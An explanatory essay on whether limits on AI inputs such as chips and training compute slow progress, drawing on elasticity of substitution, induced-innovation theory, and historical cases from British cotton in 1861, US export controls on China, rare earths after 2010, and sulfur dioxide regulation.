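# Regulating AI progress through inputs when research can substitute across inputs

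## Inputs to AI research and what it means to substitute one for another

Governments that want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI), or influence who leads it, can restrict sales of specialized chips, cap the computation used in a training run, or close off access to the strongest existing models. These are input controls, which limit or price something that goes into making a product. Regulators have long used them in other industries, often because inputs are easier to observe and count than the harm that may result. But producers have also long responded to scarce inputs by looking for substitutes, and AI developers are unusually well placed to find them because they are research organizations.

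How much a limit on one input slows AI progress depends on how easily developers can replace that input with others. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution. They also have a theory of what people invent when an input becomes scarce.

### What goes into an AI model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data is the material a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, written as source code, that determine a model's design and how it learns. Compute executes those procedures, and people measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Researchers are also an input, because they produce the other three and run the training. Existing models are increasingly an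 input as well, because developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation) and can use existing models in the research itself.

A limit on compute can affect any of its several uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training compute, which produces the finished model; experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas; and inference compute, which runs existing models. It cites an estimate that final training runs used 10% of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024, and experiments used the other 90%. A developer that loses chips may therefore lose far more experiments than finished models.

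Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It also reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Why regulators favor compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for regulating compute rather than the other inputs, including that it is detectable, excludable, and quantifiable. Compute is detectable because large clusters use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the largest known AI data center now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and because a chip busy with one user's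 work cannot do another's. Published data and algorithms are not excludable, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas the usual measures of a scientist's talent, such as citation counts, vary by field and favor older researchers.

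The fourth reason is that few firms make advanced AI chips. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs and the resulting trained model as follows.

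| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Regulators also target compute for a more bureaucratic reason. Agencies write export controls as thresholds and enforce them by licensing shipments, a system that suits chips but not ideas. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that this fit explains why compute rules persist. It accepts that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research, but objects that policymakers came to treat compute as a proxy for the risk of weaponization, which it considers doubtful. Sastry and colleagues themselves list algorithmic progress, dangerous models that need little compute, and evasion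 among the limits of their approach. All four properties concern how easily a regulator can withhold compute, not whether developers can do without it.

### Three responses to a limit

If a rule denies a laboratory nine-tenths of the chips it meant to use, the laboratory may get them anyway by buying through a middleman, renting them in a country the rule does not cover, or stocking up before the rule takes effect, which is leakage. It may accept having fewer chips and make more use of other inputs, such as more researchers, better data, and more careful planning of each experiment, which economists call substitution. Or it may invent a method that gets the same result from less compute, which economists call induced innovation.

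A regulator has good reason to distinguish leakage, substitution and invention. Leakage is a failure of coverage or enforcement, so a wider or better-enforced rule can reduce it. Substitution, such as hiring more researchers to make up for limited compute, can happen even under perfect enforcement. It raises the laboratory's costs for as long as the limit lasts, since the laboratory would presumably have hired those researchers already if that had been the cheaper way to make progress. An invention remains available after the rule ends, and once somebody publishes a compute-saving method, laboratories that never faced the limit can use it on all their chips.

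In practice, firms respond in several ways at once. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes Chinese firms responding to US chip controls by stockpiling chips, finding workarounds through cloud services and speeding up their own innovation, all in the same few years. The models those firms released are not enough to determine how much each response contributed.

### The elasticity of substitution

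The standard way to describe substitution is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI research, with $K$ for research compute and $L$ for research labor:

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

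$F$ is effective research effort. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. The British economist John Hicks introduced the concept, according to his Econlib biography. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by $\sigma$ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements, each of little use without the other, if it is below 1. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula above is undefined, and the Cobb-Douglas function $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$ replaces it.

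To see what the number does, give both inputs equal weight, set compute and labor at 1, so that output is also 1, and then cut compute to a tenth while the researchers stay. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent inside the brackets is one half, and output is $(0.5\sqrt{0.1}+0.5)^2$, or about 0.43. With an elasticity of 1 it is $\sqrt{0.1}$, about 0.32. With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, and output is $1/(0.5\times 10+0.5)$, about 0.18. The same arithmetic for milder and harsher cuts gives this:

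| Compute remaining | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 2, output never falls below 0.25, however severe the limit, because researchers alone can produce that much. With an elasticity of 0.5, output falls towards zero as compute does, and is about twice the remaining compute when little is left. In the top row, cutting compute by a tenth reduces output by 5% whatever the elasticity, so the effect of a mild limit is a poor guide to the effect of a harsh one.

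The elasticity also determines whether the laboratory can make up for lost compute by hiring. If compute falls to a tenth of its original level and the elasticity is 2, the laboratory needs about 2.8 times its original researchers to get back to an output of 1. With an elasticity of 1, it needs ten times as many. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute is what people call a bottleneck, because no number of researchers can restore the original output. Even an infinite staff would raise output only from 0.18 to 0.20.

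Equal weights are a simplification. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 151 computer-vision models and found that research with deep learning, the technique behind current AI, was roughly five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research generally. That capital is mostly computing. If developers minimize costs, an input's weight equals its share of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute's weight is therefore two-thirds, a tenfold cut in compute leaves research output at 0.30, 0.22 and 0.14 of its original level for elasticities of 2, 1 and 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, the output that would remain with no compute at all falls from 0.25 under equal weights to 0.11.

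A cut in research effort may also slow progress less than proportionally. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on $F^{\lambda}$, where $F$ is research effort and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work as effort grows. With effort at 43% of its former level, algorithms at first improve at 43% of their former pace if $\lambda$ is 1, and at 66% if $\lambda$ is one half.

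There are sensible arguments for an elasticity above 1 and for one below 1. More researchers can make up for missing compute by choosing experiments better or by trying ideas on small models first. Skeptics reply that every idea must eventually be tested at close to full scale, and that no amount of thinking can replace the test. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI laboratories fall on both sides of 1, depending on how they treat the size of experiments.

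### Effective compute

A unit of compute achieves more as knowledge improves, which the discussion so far has ignored. Researchers account for this with algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms alone cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a method that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach a level that previously took twice the compute.

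Estimates of how fast efficiency grows vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report figures of threefold a year for pretraining, the initial stage when a model learns from a mass of text, and of 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for the whole process. A developer limited to a tenth of its former compute would return to its old level of effective compute in about two years if its efficiency tripled annually, and in one year if it grew tenfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that, as efficiency grows, inspectors must monitor a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start, to catch training at a given level of capability.

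If the leading developers' training compute grows fivefold a year and their algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, their effective compute, which is the product of the two, grows fifteenfold. A developer with equally good algorithms but always a tenth of the leaders' compute would then reach the same effective compute about ten months after them. A fixed cap on compute would be much more restrictive, because the gap in compute would grow by another factor of five each year.

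These sums assume that algorithms improve at the same pace with or without the limit, and there are two reasons to doubt that. First, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. A limit on compute may therefore slow efficiency gains as well. Second, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on how much compute a developer uses. At the compute budgets of 2023, switching from the LSTM, an older network design, to the now-dominant transformer was worth a factor of 352. At a very small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade's algorithmic progress might have been worth a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over a similar period. So a developer limited to small runs could lose some of the benefit of methods it already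 knows.

Compute has also begun to supply labor. Whitfill and Wu write research labor as human researchers plus however many AI researchers the available effective compute can run. In the worked example, if AI does half of the research labor, cutting compute to a tenth also cuts labor to 0.55. With an elasticity of 2, output then falls to 0.28 rather than 0.43. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to 0.17 rather than 0.18. If AI did all the labor, a tenth of the compute would mean a tenth of the output for any elasticity, because both inputs would shrink together. So the more research AI does, the less a laboratory can make up for a compute limit by using more labor, unless it can get that labor from AI running on somebody else's computers.

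*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers research in which AI cannot yet do every task. In its model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because tasks are complements, the ones left to humans can limit the gains from the rest. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which may be another bottleneck.

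### What people invent when an input is scarce

Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, names Hicks as one of the first economists to connect scarcity with invention. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, the price change itself prompts people to invent ways of using less of it. On one historical account, high wages in eighteenth-century Britain are why inventors there developed the spinning jenny, which saved labor, and why French and Indian producers were slower to adopt it. Applied to compute, Hicks's argument implies that developers will respond to a shortage of chips by inventing methods that need fewer of them.

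*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that pull inventors in opposite directions. A scarce input is expensive, which makes it worthwhile to get more out of each unit, but an abundant input has more users, which gives inventions for it a larger market. Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution between the inputs. When they are complements, shortage raises the price of the scarce input so much that inventors work on that one. When they are substitutes, the price rises less, and the larger market leads inventors to work on the abundant one.

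Suppose a laboratory keeps all its researchers but only a tenth of its compute. It can invent either a method that triples what it gets from each unit of compute or a tool that triples what it gets from each researcher.

| Output with compute at a tenth | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invention | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Compute three times as productive | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
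| Researchers three times as productive | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the tool for researchers is nearly worthless and the laboratory should work on saving compute, as Hicks expected. If it is 2, the laboratory should work on the tool instead, which more than offsets the loss of chips. If it is 1, the two options are equally useful.

If compute and researchers are complements, a chip limit should bring faster gains in algorithmic efficiency among the developers it binds. If they are substitutes, those developers should work on making researchers, or whatever else is plentiful, more productive. The limit would then constrain them less, without an unusual jump in algorithmic efficiency that a regulator could notice. If the elasticity of substitution is above 2, the theory predicts that inventors will favor the abundant input so strongly that its relative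 price can rise. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2013) sets out this prediction and tests it on the British cotton industry of the 1860s. In AI, it would mean that chips became cheaper relative to researchers even though they were scarcer.

Scarcity can change the total amount of invention as well as its direction. Acemoglu's 2010 paper is about labor, but he notes that the mathematics is not specific to labor. Scarcity of an input encourages technological advance when new technology lowers the value of an additional unit of that input, and discourages it when new technology raises that value. The paper also gives reason for caution about the stronger claim, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes about chip controls, that a limit may leave the firms it hits more competitive. If firms in competitive markets have already chosen the best technology they can, a small shift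 in technology forced by scarcity brings them no net gain. A net gain requires that firms were investing too little beforehand, for instance because rivals could copy their discoveries. This is plausible in AI research, where much of the work has been public, but it has to be argued for.

Whether scarce compute leads to more invention or less therefore depends on how new AI methods change the value of an additional chip. The transformer raised that value because its advantage over older designs grew with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured at 2023 budgets, on a logarithmic scale, to this change. A compute shortage would tend to discourage advances like the transformer. A technique that let researchers rely on small experiments instead of large ones could lower the value of an additional chip, and a shortage would then encourage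 the search for it.

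## When an input was cut off: cotton in 1861, dual-use goods in 2007, rare earths in 2010

Economists can check these predictions against cases in which war or politics suddenly made an input scarce. The US Civil War deprived British mills of American cotton in 1861. In 2007, a US export rule restricted Chinese firms' access to some American machinery and electronics. In 2010, China restricted its exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers around the world bought from it. Inventors in the affected industries did not cause these shortages, so it is easier to treat what they did next as a response to them.

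### British mills and Indian cotton

In 1861 the cotton industry of England and Wales employed 456,646 people, nearly a tenth of all manufacturing workers, and imported all its raw cotton. The American South had supplied 77% of British cotton imports in 1860, and India 17%. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. By 1862 Britain was importing less cotton, and 74% of it came from India.

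Indian cotton was a poor replacement. Its small seeds clung to the fiber, and the saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton cut the Indian fiber short. Shippers packed the bales so tightly for the long voyage that they were hard to open, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to make them heavier. Hanlon estimates that mills lost 22% of the weight of Indian cotton as waste in 1862, against 9.6% for other cotton, if the switch to Indian cotton explains all of that year's extra waste.

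Three kinds of machine limited how much of the cotton the mills could use: gins; openers and scutchers, which loosen the packed fiber and beat out debris; and carding machines, which comb the fiber and remove more dirt. Weaving machines mattered less because the mill had already cleaned the cotton or thrown it away by that stage.

The British Patent Office sorted patents into 146 categories and many subcategories, so Hanlon could count patents for each kind of machine in each year from 1855 to 1876. He compared the three kinds that mattered for Indian cotton with 19 other groups of preparation and spinning machinery, whose makers served the same industry, went through the same slump and worked under the same patent law. If the war had simply made textile inventors busier, patents would have risen in all 22 groups. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison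 group from the change in an affected group over the same period. The other studies of these shocks use versions of it.

Before the war, the machines for handling Indian cotton accounted for 4–6% of patents in the 22 groups. Their share peaked above 15% in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867. Hanlon estimates that patenting for these machines roughly tripled relative to the rest. To check whether chance could produce such a result, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three groups, and almost none showed so large a rise.

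A patent count can rise because of trivial patents. Patent holders at the time had to pay a fee after three years to keep a patent in force, and fewer than 18% did. Among the renewed patents, the rise was at least as large, though less statistically certain because there were so few.

The order books of Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, record 53 wartime orders to alter existing carding machines, covering at least 1,085 of them. There is no record of the firm making gins before the war, but it went through four gin designs in four years and began selling one of them a month after filing a patent. Carding patents rose first because inventors could improve parts of a familiar machine. Gin patents, many for entirely new machines, did not peak until 1863–64. By 1866–68 mills were losing only 15.5–17.9% of Indian cotton as waste.

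An input that becomes more plentiful normally becomes cheaper relative to its substitutes, and Indian cotton did at first. By early 1862, its price relative to American cotton was the lowest of the period from 1855 to 1876. That relative price began to recover in October 1862, regained its pre-war level in 1863 and stayed at or above it into the 1870s, even though Indian cotton remained far more plentiful than before the war. In 1866 the relative price was about the same as in 1858, when a rebellion in India had cut supply to less than a fifth of the 1866 level.

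Like Indian cotton, Brazilian and Egyptian cotton became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but their markets were too small to interest inventors. Their relative prices stayed low, apart from a rise in Egyptian cotton after poor harvests. Better quality cannot explain why Indian cotton differed, because the quoted prices are for fixed grades, and contemporaries complained that its quality was getting worse.

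The economist Douglas Irwin estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two cottons at 1.96, just under the threshold of 2 that Acemoglu's theory requires for such a recovery. Hanlon's estimates are above 5.5 but imprecise, so the case is consistent with the theory but doesn't establish the threshold. Hanlon also acknowledges that machine makers may simply have learned by doing as they switched to building equipment for the available cotton.

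Inventors worked on the plentiful Indian cotton and did little to stretch the scarce American fiber. Mills wasted 9.6% of their cotton from outside India in 1862 and about 10% in 1866–68. A researcher who measured only how efficiently mills used American cotton would have concluded that the shortage induced no invention.

### The 2007 rule on dual-use goods

On June 19, 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued a rule that became known as the "China Military Catch-All." It required exporters of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to get a license if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put the goods to military use. Many exporters could not trace their customers' links with the Chinese military and stopped making legally risky sales.

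The BIS had published a draft in July 2006 that covered 77 product codes. After public comments it removed 18 and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported some of the 18 removed products but none of the 59. Both groups had relied on goods that US officials at one point considered sensitive.

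The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value relative to the comparison firms. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so suppliers elsewhere did not make up the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, patent applications by 41.3%, and the number of inventors named on them by 30.4%. The chance that a firm did any research rose by only 3.6 percentage points. Patenting increased soon after the rule and stayed higher until the data end in 2013.

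These firms' patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1%, and their applications on other subjects rose by 41.6%, so they did more than develop substitutes for the goods they had lost. Their Chinese suppliers of the controlled products filed 361% more applications related to those products, with no significant rise in other patents. The percentage is so large because suppliers had hardly patented in these fields before. They went from roughly one related application a year for every 50 firms to one for every 11. Liu and colleagues had to identify suppliers from tax invoices of 2014, seven years after the rule, and firms that had developed a substitute by then were more likely to appear in those invoices. This may exaggerate the effect on suppliers.

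The BIS chose the 18 excluded products by considering their military value, how much of them US firms exported and whether buyers could find them elsewhere, so the products that stayed on the list were probably harder to replace. Liu and colleagues therefore tried other comparisons. When they matched each affected firm with one that had a similar record before 2007, patenting still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A different method required complete data for every firm, which left a much smaller sample. With that method, the increase in research spending remained significant but the increase in total patents did not. Only the rise in patents related to the controlled products was significant in every comparison.

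The evidence suggests that the new patents were not simply copies of the American goods. Chinese law has since 2008 barred patents on technology already known abroad, and the number of applications that the patent office granted also rose. But a granted patent can still describe a new way of making something that foreign firms already make, which helps a firm that has lost its imports without advancing the technology as a whole.

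### Sanctions on named firms

The BIS also maintains the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a license for almost any US-origin goods, software or technology. Officials refuse licenses by default for most Chinese firms on the list. The list included 3 Chinese firms in 1997 and 345 in 2022, and it now includes more than a thousand Chinese entities.

The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched each listed firm with an unlisted one in the same sector that had a similar patent history. After listing, firms applied for 9.9% fewer patents than their matches. The drop was 14.0% when patents were weighted by citations from later patents, which suggests that quality also fell.

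The decline came entirely from firms that had previously patented with inventors in the United States, so the loss of those collaborators seems to explain it. Listed firms without such partners filed, if anything, more patents than before. Firms with US partners then worked with fewer of them, and listed firms as a group turned to inventors in richer Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. These firms probably lacked other people's knowledge more than physical goods.

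The effects spread beyond the listed firms. Other Chinese firms in the same technical fields patented less, as did firms in fields that build on the sanctioned fields. Patenting rose modestly in fields whose inventions the sanctioned fields use. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that domestic suppliers, the firms best placed to replace a missing foreign input, invented more under both kinds of control.

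Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimated that listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33% among the 149 listed firms with enough financial data. Revenue was down 35% after one year and 82% after five, though the five-year figure is based on firms listed before 2020. They found no clear effect on solvency, but they included only firms with at least three years of data after listing, which leaves out any that failed quickly.

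Albertson and colleagues also cite four other studies, from 2024 and 2025, that found increases in patents, broader measures of innovation performance or research intensity after listing. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so it can rise in a firm that is doing less research. If revenue falls by 58% and research spending by half, intensity rises by about a fifth. Patent counts do not have this flaw, so the disagreement over patenting remains.

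### Why the findings differ

The two main patent studies concern different restrictions on different firms, and they count patents differently.

| | Liu and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the US restricted | 59 product codes, for military use in China | Nearly all US-origin items, for named firms |
| Firms studied | Importers of the products | Firms that patent regularly |
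| Comparison | Importers of 18 products left off the list | Unlisted firms with similar patent records |
| Patents counted | Chinese applications, including utility models | Invention patents filed anywhere |
| Data cover | 2000–2013 | 2006–2021 |
| Change in patent applications | +41.3% | −9.9% |

A firm that loses access to one component can still buy American laboratory equipment and software, and work with American engineers on something else. A firm on the Entity List may lose all of these at once. The 2007 rule controlled a few inputs, while the Entity List comes closer to a combined control on a single firm. The studies differ as one would expect if firms invent more when they lose a component and less when they lose what they need for research.

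Cao and colleagues found that total patents fell less among firms in the top tenth of their industry by patent stock, and among firms in sectors where Chinese patenting was already close to the American level. Under the 2007 rule, firms that had patented before increased their patenting more than firms that had not. Both results suggest that companies near the technical frontier can do without foreign inputs more easily.

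Differences in measurement also explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues count utility models, a lesser form of patent that the US office does not grant. A handful of new patents can also be a large percentage increase for an importer that had filed few, while listed firms already patented heavily. And a listed company that expects to lose its foreign customers has less reason to patent abroad, even if its engineers invent as much as before. A decline in international patents would then be weaker evidence of less invention, though the total also counts filings at home.

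The length of time each study covered may matter too. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule and found that the response grew. Many of the firms that Cao and colleagues studied joined the Entity List in 2018 or 2019, so the data cover only those firms' first two or three years under sanctions. Losing a research partner interrupts work immediately, but developing a replacement for a foreign component may take years.

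A firm that can buy the same thing from another country has less need to invent a replacement. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measured how much this happened after four rounds of US semiconductor controls between 2020 and 2023. It used monthly trade data for 32 products to compare exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries and exports of uncontrolled products to China.

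US chip exports to China fell by about 21%, though this estimate barely meets the loosest common threshold for statistical significance. Exports of chip-making equipment to China from the other producers in the sample rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion above the annual average before the controls. They rose by 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan, but fell by 37.7% from Taiwan, whose chip industry works closely with American firms.

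Part of the increase was probably stockpiling. Japan and the Netherlands were preparing their own controls in 2023, and Chinese buyers had reason to order before those took effect. Bonnet and colleagues measured trade and did not look at invention, but their result matters for interpreting the patent studies. If other suppliers can still sell an input, a control may not restrict it much, and so may not prompt much invention. The 2007 rule prompted research among firms whose imports from all countries had fallen by more than half.

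### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny quantities, in magnets, catalysts, lasers and batteries. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 its government cut the export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, reports emerged that China had stopped shipments of rare earths in retaliation. China raised its export taxes on rare earths in 2011. Prices rose tenfold for some elements and 45-fold for others.

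New mines could not fill the gap quickly. A processing plant in Malaysia started up in 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened in 2015 and soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. China removed the quotas in 2015, after the United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada won a case against it at the World Trade Organization.

Most of the research on such shocks concerns the restricted good itself. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, instead studied the industries that use rare earths. Standard statistics do not record which ones do, so the researchers built their own table from US Geological Survey data on five elements. They then scored each industry $s$ by its exposure to the shock:

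$$\text{Sensitivity}_s=\sum_e r_{se}\,c_e$$

Here $r_{se}$ is how much of element $e$ the industry needs, both directly and through the components it buys. The weight $c_e$ measures how hard the element is to replace, from 0 if perfect substitutes exist to 100 if there are none. It comes from materials experts' assessment of the technology available in 2008, before the shock, so later inventions could not affect it. An industry that needs dysprosium for magnets scores higher than one that needs the same amount of an element with good substitutes.

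To measure invention, the researchers collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths or related technologies. They had a language model pick out patents on ways to use the metals better or replace them, and assign each patent to an industry. In one Korean patent, for a position sensor that needs no rare-earth magnet, the stated reason for the invention is the recent price rise. The model also selected a patent on rubber for golf balls that uses a neodymium catalyst, which suggests that the category includes work with little connection to the shortage.

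Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010, relative to less exposed industries. In China, where manufacturers still had plentiful rare earths, there was no significant difference. The electric car and wind turbine industries, which use rare-earth magnets, were growing at the same time. If their growth had driven the patenting, the same difference should have appeared in China. New patenting also fell back after 2015, once the restrictions had ended.

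Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labor is well below 1 in many industries. Invention went to the scarce input, as the theory predicts for complements. But the researchers infer the elasticity from how patenting responded to prices, using the same theory of directed invention. The theory can therefore account for the data, but the estimate does not test the theory independently.

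The contrast with cotton, where invention went to the plentiful input, also depends partly on how researchers define the inputs. Alfaro and colleagues count a motor that needs no rare earths as an extreme case of saving rare earths. Hanlon counts a machine that helps mills use Indian cotton as an improvement to Indian cotton, but by the rule used for rare earths, it could count as saving American cotton. In both cases inventors made it easier to manage without the scarce material.

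### Output after the shortages

Inventions did not keep the British mills running. Cotton output fell by as much as half during the war, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or went on short time. Cutting waste from 22% of Indian cotton to 15.5–17.9% would have given mills only 5–8% more yarn from each pound. New machines may have helped in other ways, for instance by letting mills use fiber they would have rejected, but Hanlon does not estimate how much they raised output.

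Production recovered almost immediately after the war, when total cotton imports did. American supplies stayed low until 1870, so the mills relied more on Indian cotton and on the machines that had made it usable. British firms sold textile machinery all over the world, and Hanlon suggests that the main beneficiaries of the inventions may have been spinners in continental Europe, Japan, China and India, who depended more on Indian cotton.

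The Chinese firms affected by the 2007 rule did much better. Relative to the comparison firms, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%, with no clear change in profits or employment. These losses are small given that their imports of controlled goods from the United States had fallen by nearly 90%. Their research may have largely replaced the missing goods, or those goods may never have contributed much to sales. The estimates cannot separate these explanations, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in productivity. Firms on the Entity List lost far more revenue, which makes it hard to argue that induced invention generally compensates for sanctions.

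Of the three cases, rare earths offer the most favorable evidence of recovery. Outside China, exports from an industry one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage than average grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster after 2010, relative to less exposed industries in the same country. The effect was larger in Europe and Japan, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the United States. Because these gains are relative, they would not reveal a loss common to all industries.

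The affected manufacturers also had unusual advantages. Many were in rich countries and had strong research departments, and they needed so little of the metals that they could probably keep producing despite higher metal prices while engineers looked for alternatives. AI laboratories spend most of their development budgets on compute, so they would find a comparable price rise much harder to absorb.

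To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade. When the model holds technology fixed, China's restrictions considerably reduce income in other countries and cause a boom in China. When firms can redirect their research, nearly all of the foreign losses disappear, and China keeps only a modest gain. The model doesn't estimate how long this adjustment takes, which a government would need to know to judge how much time a restriction gains.

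## Sulfur dioxide: required scrubbers compared with tradable permits

US rules on sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants allow a more direct comparison of input controls with outcome controls, because Congress tried both on one industry. In 1977 it effectively required new plants to install a particular machine, the scrubber. In 1990 it capped the industry's total emissions and let each plant decide how to comply. The comparison is imperfect because the capped plants were mostly older ones that the scrubber rule had never covered, but economists have good data on inventions and compliance costs under each rule.

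### How a plant can cut its emissions

Sulfur dioxide forms when a power plant burns coal that contains sulfur. In the air it turns into sulfuric acid, which falls as acid rain, and into fine particles that harm people's health. A scrubber removes the gas from the exhaust before it leaves the smokestack.

Plants can also change the coal they burn. Chan, Chupp and colleagues report in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (2017) that coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana contains about 0.4 pounds of sulfur per million British thermal units (MMBtu) of heat. The high-sulfur coals of Illinois and northern Appalachia contain 2.6 to 2.9 pounds, and each pound of sulfur becomes about two pounds of sulfur dioxide. A plant can burn low-sulfur coal alone, blend it with high-sulfur coal, or generate less electricity.

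Powder River coal gives less heat, so a boiler designed for eastern coal needs alterations to burn it efficiently. A scrubber usually costs much more. Chan and colleagues put its average cost at $1.01 per MMBtu, about as much as many plants paid for the coal itself. Construction accounts for nearly three-quarters of that cost.

### From a required machine to a cap

Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, new plants could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per MMBtu, and a plant could meet that limit by buying cleaner coal. After the 1977 amendments, cleaner coal alone was not enough for boilers whose construction began after September 18, 1978. Most of them had to remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide from their exhaust. A plant that emitted less than 0.6 pounds per MMBtu had to remove only 70%, but that still took a scrubber. As Popp (2001) explains in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean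 Air Act of 1990*, Congress wanted to protect miners' jobs in states that produced high-sulfur coal.

The 1990 amendments repealed the 90% requirement and created a market in permits, called allowances. Each allowance let its holder emit one ton of sulfur dioxide. The government gave plants a fixed number every year. A plant that emitted more than its allocation had to buy allowances from others, and one that emitted less could sell the surplus or save it for later. The market opened in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units. In 2000 it expanded to about 3,200 units under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level.

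### One plant under both rules

Suppose a plant burns coal that yields 20 million MMBtu of heat and 50,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, and must cut its emissions by 90%, to 5,000 tons. It can install a scrubber for $1.00 per MMBtu, or it can buy coal with a tenth of the sulfur for an extra $0.11 per MMBtu and alter its boiler for another $0.09. The scrubber cost and the coal premium are close to the averages that Chan and colleagues report for plants in the South, but the boiler cost is an assumption.

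| | Scrubber rule | Permit market |
|---|---|---|
| What the plant does | Installs a scrubber | Switches coal |
| Emissions cut | 45,000 tons | 45,000 tons |
| Cost per year | $20 million | $4 million |
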